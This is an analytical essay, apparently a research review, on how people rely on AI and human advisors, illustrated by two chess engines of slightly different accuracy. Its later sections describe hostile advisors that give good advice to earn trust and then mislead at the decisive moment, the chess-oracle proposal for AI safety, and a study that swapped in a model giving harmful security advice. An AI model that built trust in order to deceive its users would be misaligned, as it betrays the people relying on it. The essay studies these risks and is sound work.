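Jones and colleagues found that without feedback, people relied equally on an assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong. They did not test advisors of similar quality. But advisors A and B, which are right on 99% and 98% of moves, differ far less than those two assistants, so a player has far less to notice in their records. A player who never finds out which recommendations were right should therefore not come to rely on A more than on B.

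This argument starts from the 1-point difference in how often the always-right and always-wrong groups switched in Experiment 2. Those groups had 85 people between them, and the difference is uncertain by about 13 points either way. But even a true difference of 14 points would be small for assistants 100 points apart in accuracy. If reliance changed in proportion to accuracy, a 14-point difference would shrink to 0.14 points for two advisors one point apart, and the 34-point difference found with feedback in Experiment 1 would shrink to about a third of a point. In Lee and See's terms, trust had poor resolution even with feedback.

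The arithmetic in the earlier sections implies that a smaller gap is harder to notice. If A and B each gave advice on four questions, both would have a perfect record 89% of the time. In an experiment as short as this one, most people could not tell A from B even with perfect feedback.

It is less certain that chess players are in the same position as these participants. Five conversations are very few, and people might eventually add up the small signs of unreliability they notice. Reliance showed no trend over the first four conversations in Experiment 2, but an experiment lasting months could turn out differently.

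The questions were also so hard that most participants had little basis for checking the advice. A strong chess player spots some blunders immediately, just as confident participants recognized some false claims. A weak player, who needs the engines most, is more like the participants who were guessing.

Another difference is that the assistant was instructed to persuade. A chess engine that misjudges a position doesn't invent facts to defend its move, so its errors might be easier to see. But even when the sources gave bare hints with no arguments, people without feedback followed the always-right and always-wrong ones about equally (19% and 16%). This only partly answers the objection, because a bare hint gives people almost nothing to judge.

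The most serious objection is that the researchers deliberately made agreement uninformative. Outside the laboratory, an advisor that is always wrong would keep contradicting things people know, and many would notice, so the study doesn't show that people can never tell such an advisor from a perfect one. The objection matters much less for A and B, because the player described earlier sides with A in only 53% of disagreements and would need about 1,450 games to detect the difference.

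Chess players get some feedback, because they see who wins. The no-feedback experiments are a good model of a single game, or of a few games that the player never analyzes. Over hundreds of games, results give slow and noisy evidence, and a player who checks every game with a much stronger engine is closer to the participants in Experiment 1. The argument is therefore strongest for a weak player who has played only a few games and doesn't review them.

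### Choosing between two advisors

In *The Expert and The Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) asked participants 11 multiple-choice questions about economic policy and showed them what two computerized advisors recommended for each. One advisor had an 85% chance of giving the answer that academic economists agreed on. The other always gave the answer most popular with laypeople in a pilot study, which was right for 6 of the 11 questions, or 55%. Participants knew that one advisor was more accurate but not which one.

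Participants then chose one advisor to answer all 11 questions for them and earned money for each right answer. Most chose the less accurate advisor, whose answers resembled their own. Most of the data came from sessions where the researchers had explained exactly how that advisor chose its answers, and the majority still preferred it.

In the last stage, participants went through the questions again, learned the right answer after each one and could switch advisors at any time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how fast they should have learned. If only one advisor gets a question right, the odds that it is the better one rise by a factor of

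(0.85 × 0.45) / (0.55 × 0.15) ≈ 4.6.

When one advisor has been the only one right on three more questions than the other, the odds that it is the better advisor are about 100 to 1. For A and B in the running example, each question of lead multiplies the odds by only 2.02, so the same lead gives odds of about 8 to 1.

Participants abandoned the worse advisor much more slowly than someone following the formula would, and many never did. Their choices fit a simple model in which people repeat choices that have worked and are slow to change. The design may have caused part of the delay, because the screen showed only the right answer and the chosen advisor's answer, so participants had to remember what the other advisor had recommended.

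This experiment is closer to the question of two competing advisors than any by Jones and colleagues. It shows that people can prefer the worse of two advisors and stay with it despite immediate feedback and a financial reward. But the accuracy gap was 30 points, and the researchers designed the worse advisor to share people's misconceptions. An advisor that is slightly worse for some other reason would appeal less, although its errors would also be much harder to notice.

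### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In most everyday uses of AI, people decide when to ask for advice. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven puzzles from a test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation.

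The first study had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

The 79.8% overstates the harm somewhat, because it covers only puzzles on which people asked for help, and many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. Since the gain was larger than the loss, a chatbot that was wrong about half the time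 slightly improved the average result. It also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

In a second study, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. They followed wrong advice 72% of the time under the limit and 75% of the time without it.

The third study, with 450 people, tested a remedy. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither rewards nor feedback. The first group rejected wrong advice more often than the second (42.3% vs. 20.0%) and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% vs. 87.6%).

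With the remedy, these people became better at judging the advice as well as more suspicious of it. By the formulas given earlier, their discrimination (d′) was 0.31 without the remedy and 1.22 with it. Their bias towards accepting advice (c) changed much less, and was −1.00 without the remedy and −0.81 with it. A d′ of 1.22 would be enough to do better than always following A in the running example, but the comparison is loose, because telling a puzzle's right answer from a tempting wrong one may be much easier than choosing between two plausible chess moves.

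Shaw and Nave always combined the payments with the feedback, so their study cannot show how much each contributed. Feedback probably accounts for some of the improvement, since Jones and colleagues found that it had an effect when people weren't paid for right answers. Payment may have given people a reason to check the advice, which feedback alone would not have done. With both, people still followed wrong advice 58% of the time.

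### When people take too little advice

Shaw and Nave cite research that found the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, in which people often used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). They also cite a study of *algorithm appreciation*, in which people frequently preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). The two findings are compatible if people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see one fail, which is roughly what Jones and colleagues found with feedback.

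Both lines of research compare a machine with a person. With two machines, a player who loses trust in one after an error can switch to the other. Suppose a player notices every blunder they play and changes engines after each one. They stay with A for 100 moves on average and with B for 50, so they blunder on two moves in 150, or 1.33%. This is better than choosing an engine at random on every move (1.5%) but worse than always using A (1%).

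A player who permanently abandons the first engine to make a visible error takes a bigger risk. Even if the player can see both engines' errors, A will be the first to err alone in a third of cases. The player is then left with B and blunders on 2% of moves from then on.

Chess players can also be reluctant to take good advice. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to evaluate chess positions by choosing one of four numbers, then showed them a human advisor's answers and let them revise their own. One advisor was an International Master rated 2335 who was right on 75% of the positions, and the other was an unrated casual player who was right on 15%.

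After the master's advice, the weaker half of the players improved from 32.9% correct to 42.5%, and the stronger half from 41.2% to 50.8%. A simple rule that followed an advisor whenever the advisor was likely to be more accurate than the player would have added another 30 percentage points for the weaker half and 22 for the stronger half. Even when players knew the advice came from a player rated 2335, they kept their own answer in about half of the disagreements.

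Some players did not know which of the two advisors they had and received no feedback on the positions. The researchers found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' main result, although the chess players mostly ignored advice and the students mostly accepted it. In both studies, people without feedback failed to detect a very large difference in quality from the advice alone.

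Labels were more effective. When players knew who was advising them, they adopted the master's answer in about 40% of disagreements and the casual player's in 10% to 14%. But these advisors were 60 percentage points apart, and the players understood what a rating of 2335 meant, so the result doesn't show that they would distinguish between engines labeled 98% and 99%.

Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* extrapolates these findings to AI advice in fields such as medicine and engineering, although both advisors were human. Bouacida and colleagues themselves note that chess players have regarded computer analysis as the gold standard since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A player who ignores a master might still follow an engine.

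There is some evidence that people also resist AI advice in games. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes an AI that recommended moves in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Novices followed about a third of its recommendations and experienced players tended to disregard them, although the advice helped novices compete with veterans. But a Diplomacy player can have several good moves, so rejecting one recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake.

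Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found resistance to AI judgments in lie detection. They showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, with an AI's verdict on whether the writer was lying. Some participants saw a model presented as 89% accurate, and others saw one presented as 54% accurate.

People followed the more accurate model more closely, but in both groups their answers differed more from the model's verdicts when those verdicts were more confident, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. This may be partly because a person who gives moderate answers will be further from an extreme verdict than from a moderate one. That wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more. Loconte and colleagues point to people's tendency to assume honesty, the social consequences of a false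 accusation, and participants' overestimation of their own ability to detect lies. Human judgement either worsened the model's performance or didn't improve it.

### What decides which way people err

How sure people are of their own answer seems to matter most. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' assistant changed the answers of 89% of people on questions where they had felt unsure, but only about 44% on questions where they had felt certain and been right. Bouacida and colleagues' players had trained in chess and already committed to an answer, which may explain some of their stubbornness. Being sure of an answer is different from being skilled in the subject, though, and the students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion in it.

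How people receive advice also affects whether they follow it. In Experiment 3, which randomly assigned people to conversations or hints, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Like the people given hints, the tournament players saw no argument for the advice, only another person's answers. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to open the chatbot, and people who ask for help are probably more willing to take it than people who get it without asking.

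The consequences of following advice can increase or decrease reliance on it. Calling someone a liar carries a social risk that accepting the answer to a puzzle does not. Visible errors reduce reliance, and payment combined with feedback makes people more selective. These explanations rest partly on comparisons between studies with different tasks and participants, so they are less certain than the effects of feedback and conversation that Jones and colleagues measured within a single experiment.

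A chess player who asks an engine for advice is therefore likely to accept too much of it if they have no idea what to play, and too little if they already have a move in mind. With two engines, a player who has a move in mind can keep it and still appear to be taking advice if one engine recommends it. If that engine is B, the player's reluctance to change their mind leads to the same mistake as trusting B too much.

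## Rare errors and delayed results

Feedback helped the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments because it came right after each conversation and the bad assistants were wrong at least half the time. Advisor B, by contrast, gives 49 sound recommendations for every blunder, and a game may end long after the move that lost it, so a player can follow the results closely and still misjudge B.

### Acting as if rare events were rarer

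In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa simple choices between two gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read a description of each gamble, including the probabilities. The other half saw a button for each gamble. Each press showed one random outcome, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

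One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Another choice was between a 25% chance of winning 3 points and a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points, which is slightly better on average. The 2.5% probability is close to B's error rate. Among students who read the description, 64% chose the less likely win, compared with 12% of those who learned from experience. In all six problems, the students who learned from experience chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant in five.

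Small samples explain part of this. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, about seven times per button, and 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected chose the gamble with that loss, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Recent outcomes also had more influence than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%. A rare event is seldom among the latest outcomes, so it has too little influence even on someone who has seen many outcomes.

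In the running example, a player who recognizes every blunder would see the following.

| Moves seen from each engine | No blunder from A | No blunder from B | B has no more blunders than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 87% | 88% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| 40 | 67% | 45% | 58% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 39% |

After a full game of advice from each engine, B's record is more likely than not to look at least as good as A's. Playing more games helps the player tell the engines apart only if they remember the earlier games. If the player judges B by its last 20 recommendations, B will seem faultless 67% of the time, however many games they have played.

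Fox and Hadar objected that the students' choices came from sampling error, meaning that people judge correctly from what they saw but happen to see too few rare events. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The dispute makes little difference to a player's first few games, when B's blunders are scarce in any case. It matters later, because a complete written record would correct a sampling error but might not help someone who gives too little weight to the blunders in it.

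Underweighting rare errors removes the player's main reason to avoid B, so a small, regular advantage can be enough to make the player choose B. Without such an advantage, underweighting doesn't favor B, since the player also underweights A's errors. If B answers faster or agrees with the player more often, the player gets that benefit on almost every move and suffers one extra blunder per 100 moves. The students faced a similar choice between a small certain loss and a rare large one, and most of those who learned from experience risked the large one.

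### Complacency

Someone who has seen dozens of good recommendations in a row may also stop checking them, which researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A chess player who is watching the clock and planning an attack has similarly divided attention.

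Checking less is partly reasonable, because a player has to check an average of 50 of B's recommendations to find one blunder, and 100 of A's. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, cites Bastani and Cachon's analysis showing that the pay needed to keep human supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. For example, if a supervisor earned a bonus for each blunder caught, the bonus would have to be twice as large for A as for B to make each check worth the same.

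Dratsch and colleagues tested how experts respond to bad advice after a run of good advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

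When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the very experienced. The experiment can't show how much of these drops was due to the good start, because every radiologist had one. The later errors were also far more common than B's, so the radiologists had many more chances to become suspicious.

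### Missing errors because they are rare

People who do check are more likely to miss something if they seldom find it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and study it mainly with visual searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage check, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled.

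elEconomista gives Wolfe's figures for another experiment, in which 13 volunteers looked for guns and knives in bags. They missed about 7% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one and about 30% when 2% did. B blunders on 2% of moves. If a player missed 30% of these blunders, they would notice one on only 1.4% of moves, and 57% of games would pass without a noticed blunder. A weak player probably misses far more than this, because a gun is easier to recognize than a move that loses six moves later.

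*Flow-by-Flow* argues from such findings that checking can become more burdensome as AI becomes more accurate. Even so, Wolfe's figures imply that fewer errors get through when errors are rarer. When half of the bags contained a weapon, 3.5% of all bags got through with one, compared with 0.6% when weapons were rare. Missed weapons became only about six times rarer when weapons became 25 times rarer. By the same reasoning, switching from B to A would still reduce unnoticed blunders, though perhaps by less than half.

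The rarity of each kind of error may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. B's blunders also come in many kinds, such as overlooked pins and trapped pieces, so each kind is rarer than blunders in general.

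One of several explanations researchers have offered for the prevalence effect is that people become readier to answer "nothing there" or, in the terms used earlier, that their response bias shifts towards accepting. This is partly sensible when nearly every move is sound. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions another explanation, that in some circumstances people get used to pressing the "absent" key and respond too quickly. This would matter less to a player who has minutes to think about each move.

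A third explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The researchers could not control whose mind wandered, so the result is weaker evidence that mind wandering causes misses than that the two are associated.

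*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that researchers have had difficulty reducing it.

### Silent and visible errors

Recent experiments with AI agents have tested whether people notice errors when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python each complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a "silent" defect that the automatic checks missed. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

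Participants failed to correct 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced programmers caught more defects than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people also missed small but important errors when they read an agent's account of its steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

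Dissanayake and colleagues' participants corrected 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their first solutions had done, they corrected 51% in the last three. Seeing the results seemed to help, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A visible failure seems to have had a much shorter effect. Participants corrected a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If vigilance fades this quickly, it will usually be gone by B's next blunder, which comes 50 moves later on average. But the 1-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and defects were so common in this study that it is weak evidence about rare ones.

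*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarizes studies of repeated choices that suggest a different pattern. People's sensitivity to a rare event fell at first, was lowest about three choices after the event, peaked 12 to 15 choices after it, and then faded. The two results may not conflict, because checking code for defects is different from choosing between gambles. If the second pattern holds for chess advice, a player would be least worried about B a few moves after a blunder and most worried about a dozen moves after it, when the game may be over.

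Some rare errors make a strong impression. In four experiments by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make "blatant" mistakes, meaning ones that even people with limited expertise confidently recognize. This could lead a player to abandon the better engine. Suppose A's blunders are all simple oversights that the player notices, while three quarters of B's have refutations too long for the player to see. The player then notices blunders on 1% of A's moves and 0.5% of B's, and concludes that B is twice as reliable. Two engines of the same design would more likely show the opposite pattern, since the stronger one should make fewer simple oversights.

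### Results that come late

A player who learns of an error only at the end of a game also has to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with two AI advisors. Their 26 participants, all video game players, commanded a carrier and five aircraft in a naval battle. DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft should protect the carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many should attack the enemy's carrier.

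Each participant played six games. They decided once a minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds for each decision. A running score was visible throughout, but the final score appeared only after the last decision.

An aircraft could stay active for at most two minutes and then could not return, so timing mattered. Participants scored best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but DefenseAI tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack affected scores less, so participants had the most to gain from changing how they defended, which often meant overriding DefenseAI.

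Participants who had attacked early often switched to attacking later after bad games, and were more likely to keep attacking early after good ones, a statistically reliable difference. Heavy losses also made participants' overall strategy more cautious than large wins did, although the best-scoring defense was towards the riskier end of the range. Parakh and Feigh suggest that participants attributed their losses to too little defense and held attackers in reserve, without changing how they defended. They conclude that people blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong advisor.

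The evidence that people changed their attack is stronger than the evidence that they blamed the wrong thing. The main analysis of attack timing included only pairs of games in which the participant kept the same defensive strategy, so it can't show that people changed their attack instead of their defense. A second analysis allowed limited changes in defense and found the same pattern. But many participants who had followed a strategy like DefenseAI's switched to a different one after a bad game. Parakh and Feigh's criticism is that participants often failed to move towards the defense that worked best.

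The study has other limits besides its small size. Parakh and Feigh collected ratings of trust in each advisor but did not analyze them, so they inferred blame from what participants did next. They identified the best strategy from scores in these particular games. No group received faster feedback, so the study can't show that the delay caused the mistakes.

DefenseAI and OffenseAI also had different jobs, whereas rival chess engines both recommend a move in the same position. A commander who distrusts OffenseAI can change the attack and still follow DefenseAI, but a chess player who rejects one engine usually follows the other. Misplaced blame could do more harm in chess because it could move the player from engine A to engine B. However, a chess player can compare the two engines' moves directly, which was impossible with DefenseAI and OffenseAI.

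The naval game also shows how results can make worse advisors look better. Participants had well-trained advisors in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Scores tended to be positive in easy games and negative in hard ones, so anyone judging the advisors by final score would have tended to prefer the poorly trained ones. Similarly, a chess player who saves the stronger of two engines for the strongest opponents could lose more often with it and conclude that it is the weaker one.

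### Which move lost the game?

Parakh and Feigh compare their participants' difficulty to the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, where a program that learns from rewards has to work out which of its many earlier decisions were responsible for a result. For example, a program that loses a game after 40 moves has only the loss to help it work out which moves to change.

A chess player who uses both engines in one game has the same problem. Suppose the player doesn't know which engine is A, follows the left one on some moves and the right one on the others, and loses. If a single blunder is enough to lose the game, how much the player can learn from the loss depends on how many moves they played with each engine.

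| Moves following left engine | Moves following right engine | Chance of losing if left is A | Chance of losing if left is B | A loss raises the odds that left is B by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 33% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 40% | 51% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 45% | 45% | 1.0 |

A player who alternates between the engines to be fair to both, dividing the moves equally, learns nothing from the result about which is better, because the chance of losing is 45% whichever engine is on the left. After a hundred such games, the player would know how well the two engines do together but would still have no reason, from the results alone, to prefer either.

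Finding the losing move solves this problem. If the player discovers that the right-hand engine recommended it, the odds double that the left-hand engine is A, as they do after any disagreement in which the player learns which engine was right. But the losing move is often hard to find because the damage may appear much later.

For example, suppose the player follows B's advice on move 18 and captures a pawn, which gives the opponent a winning attack that the player doesn't see and that takes eight moves to develop. On move 26, the player follows A, which recommends giving up a rook because every other move leads to checkmate. The player remembers losing a rook on A's advice and blames A, although A's move was the best available and the pawn capture had already lost the game.

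A simple model shows how much a delay like this can matter. Suppose one blunder decides each lost game, the damage becomes visible *k* moves later, and the player blames whichever engine they are following at that point. Let *s* be the chance that the player follows the same engine on the next move as on the current one. If the player uses both engines equally often, the chance of blaming the right one is

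½ + ½ (2*s* − 1)^*k*.

If the player follows the same engine on the next move 90% of the time and the damage takes eight moves to appear, they blame the right engine in 58% of losses. B causes two thirds of the losses, but the player blames it for only 53% of all losses. By the statistical standards used earlier, the player would need about 2,500 lost games to detect that B gets more of the blame, compared with about 70 if they always found the losing move. If the player chooses an engine at random on every move, *s* is 50% and the blame doesn't help show which engine is worse.

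The player may also credit an engine for a bad move that goes unpunished. In the earlier example, only one blunder in six loses the game, and the other five don't affect the result. A player who wins after one of those five may even remember it as a bold move that worked.

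## An advisor that misleads on purpose

Advisors A and B err by accident, so many of their blunders come when the player can still recover. A hostile advisor, designed to make the player lose, can choose when to give bad advice, so it can do more harm with fewer bad recommendations. Because the rest of its advice is good, its record may look better than an honest advisor's.

### Accidental and chosen errors

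Suppose again that only one accidental blunder in six loses the game. Suppose also that a hostile advisor recommends a blunder only when it will lose the game, does so at most once per game, and the player always follows its advice.

| Advisor | Error rate | Blunders in 12 games | Games lost to a blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (accidental errors) | 1% | 4.8 | 6.5% |
| B (accidental errors) | 2% | 9.6 | 12.5% |
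| Hostile, one blunder in eight games | 0.3% | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Hostile, same error rate as A | 1% | 4.8 | 40% |
| Hostile, same error rate as B | 2% | 9.6 | 80% |

The advisor in the third row causes the player to lose twice as many games as A does, but a player who checked a dozen games and counted blunders would probably conclude that it was better.

Timing matters most when the majority of errors are harmless. If every blunder lost the game, the player would lose 55% of games because of B and 80% because of a hostile advisor with the same error rate. That difference is much smaller than the one in the table. In Keren's simulations, a single strong move helped only at a well-chosen moment, which suggests that timing matters a great deal in real chess.

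The table overstates the harm a hostile advisor could do, because it won't always have an opportunity to give fatal advice and players sometimes refuse advice. Players can also see that they are losing, even if they can't see why. A player who loses 80% of games with an advisor will soon stop using it, so a hostile advisor has to limit the harm it does in each game if it is to stay in use for many games. It has no such reason to hold back in a single important game.

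A player who notices a bad recommendation may still be unable to tell whether it was a mistake or deliberate, like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study. If the player takes a deliberate blunder for an accident, they will expect the next one to come at random rather than when it would do the most harm.

### Earning trust in order to exploit it

Economists have studied this strategy for decades. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In these models, that person benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation to mislead them.

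Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested whether people do this and whether it works. In each of 20 rounds, a sender told a receiver whether a hidden number was 0 or 1. The receiver chose an answer anywhere between the two, earned more the closer it was to the truth, and then learned the number. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's answer was from the truth.

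About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. A standard game-theoretic analysis, which assumes that everyone reasons perfectly, predicted about 14%. It also predicted that this tactic would earn no more than the others in use, but the tactic earned more because most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were not cautious in the fifth round.

The receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that many receivers assumed a human sender had that same chance of lying in every round. On that assumption, each true message doubles the odds that the sender is a machine. These odds start at 1 to 4 and reach 4 to 1 after four true messages, so the receiver puts the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10%. Out of 100 senders, however, 20 were machines and about 22 were people who used the tactic. If all the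 other senders had lied before the fifth round, the fifth message from a sender who had not yet lied would be false 53% of the time.

A chess player could make the same mistake. If the player assumes that a hostile advisor gives bad advice half the time, ten good suggestions in a row make the odds that the advisor is honest about a thousand times higher. But if a hostile advisor would also have given ten good suggestions, the player has learned nothing about its intentions.

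*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a similar pattern with an AI advisor. Participants did five cybersecurity tasks with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three, then the researchers secretly switched to a model trained to give coherent but harmful advice, such as a recommendation to use three-character passwords. Eight participants carried out all of the bad advice and four carried out some of it. Since the chatbot always started well, the study can't show how much the good start contributed. The title also suggests that some people relied on advice they didn't believe.

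### The chess oracle proposal

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess programs to study hostile advice. An "oracle" here is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Some researchers see this restriction as a way to use a very powerful AI more safely, but the oracle's answers may be meant to do harm. The chess programs would be a small-scale model of that problem.

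In this setup, a player gets one advisor at the start of a game. The advisor is far stronger than both the player and the opponent. It is either friendly and tries to help the player win, or hostile and tries to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each type but not which one they have.

Consider a player who must either follow all of the advice or ignore it all. Let *f* be the chance that the advisor is friendly, *v* the player's expected score alone, *g* the score with friendly advice and *h* the score with hostile advice. Following is better if

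*f* > (*v* − *h*) / (*g* − *h*).

If the player would score 0.5 alone, 0.99 with friendly advice and 0 with hostile advice, the player should follow the advice only when *f* is above about 51%. In a nearly lost position where *v* is 0.05, *f* only has to be above 5%, because the player has little to lose. Miller and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a prize is behind one of *N* doors and only the advisor knows which. A player who can open one door should follow the advice whenever *f* is greater than 1/*N*.

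Miller and colleagues were more interested in cases where *f* is too low for the player to benefit from following every piece of advice. The player can then benefit only by choosing which advice to follow, and may do best to ignore it all. They wanted to find the value of *f* below which a skilled player stops listening. They would consider a threshold of 40% worse news for the safe use of powerful oracles than a threshold of 20%.

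To find out, they proposed training four programs: a player, a friendly advisor, a hostile advisor and an opponent. The programs would learn through self-play, as AlphaZero did with chess. The player would pick a move before seeing the advice, then keep it or switch to a recommended one, which would show whether the advice had any effect. Once the advisors were trained, people could take the player's place.

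A hostile advisor in this setup has to give mostly good advice, because the player stops listening if it recommends an obvious blunder. It therefore has to steer the game towards positions where a move looks good but turns out to be bad several moves later. This requires knowledge of how people see the board as well as knowledge of chess.

The strategy is risky for the hostile advisor. If the opponent misses the refutation, the player may discover it and realize what the advisor was doing. And if the advisor gives too much good advice while building trust, the player may reach a position strong enough to win without help.

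A friendly advisor, by contrast, has to prove that it is friendly. Perfect play can look bizarre to people, as in some endgames that computers have solved completely, and a player who fears deception may reject the best move because it looks strange. Suppose the best move would give an expected score of 0.60, but the player accepts it only half the time and otherwise plays their own move, worth 0.45, for an average of 0.525. A plainer move worth 0.55 that the player accepts 95% of the time averages 0.545, so the friendly advisor should recommend it. Its advice may therefore be slightly worse, move for move, than that of a hostile advisor that gives perfect advice until the decisive moment.

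A friendly advisor also can't prove its intentions by explaining them, because a hostile one could give the same explanation. Miller and colleagues use another game with doors to show when an advisor's actions can prove its intentions. The player opens two doors in turn, with a suggestion from the advisor before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the others nothing. A friendly advisor suggests the great prize first. A hostile one never would, because afterwards it could do no worse than keep the player from the small prize. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second suggestion. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types of advisor act differently and so reveal which type they are.

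Now suppose another door hides a trap. The trap works only if the player opens that door second, and it takes away far more than the great prize is worth. A hostile advisor will let the player win the great prize if this persuades the player to open the trapped door. It can copy anything a friendly advisor does to earn trust.

Chess seems closer to the game with the trap. A hostile advisor can suggest thirty good moves and still make the player lose with one bad one, because checkmate ends the game regardless of any advantage the player had gained.

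### The first Deception Chess game

In late 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried something similar with human advisors. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a weak player received advice from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The player knew about the deception but not which advisor was honest. In Miller and colleagues' terms, any one advisor had a one-in-three chance of being friendly, but the player could compare advice from all three, and the advisors could argue with one another.

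The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisors 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest advisor, and the liars were two forum members who posted as Aphyer and AdamYedidia. The opponent was the chess program Komodo 12, at a setting Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score 0.09 points per game. All four people discussed each move in an online chat for about two and a half hours.

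The liars began with good advice. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later. Adam was more aggressive, and on move 17 he suggested a pawn advance that became Alex's first serious mistake. Zane had considered two replies to it but missed the one the computer played.

On move 21, Alex had to choose between an active queen move to d5 and a more passive one to d3. Zane favored the active move. Aphyer privately agreed that it was clearly best but told Alex that the queen could get trapped there and that the suggestion was probably a plot by Zane. Alex believed this and played the passive move. The participants later analyzed the game with an engine and found that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's attempt to deceive Alex had saved him from a move that might have lost the game.

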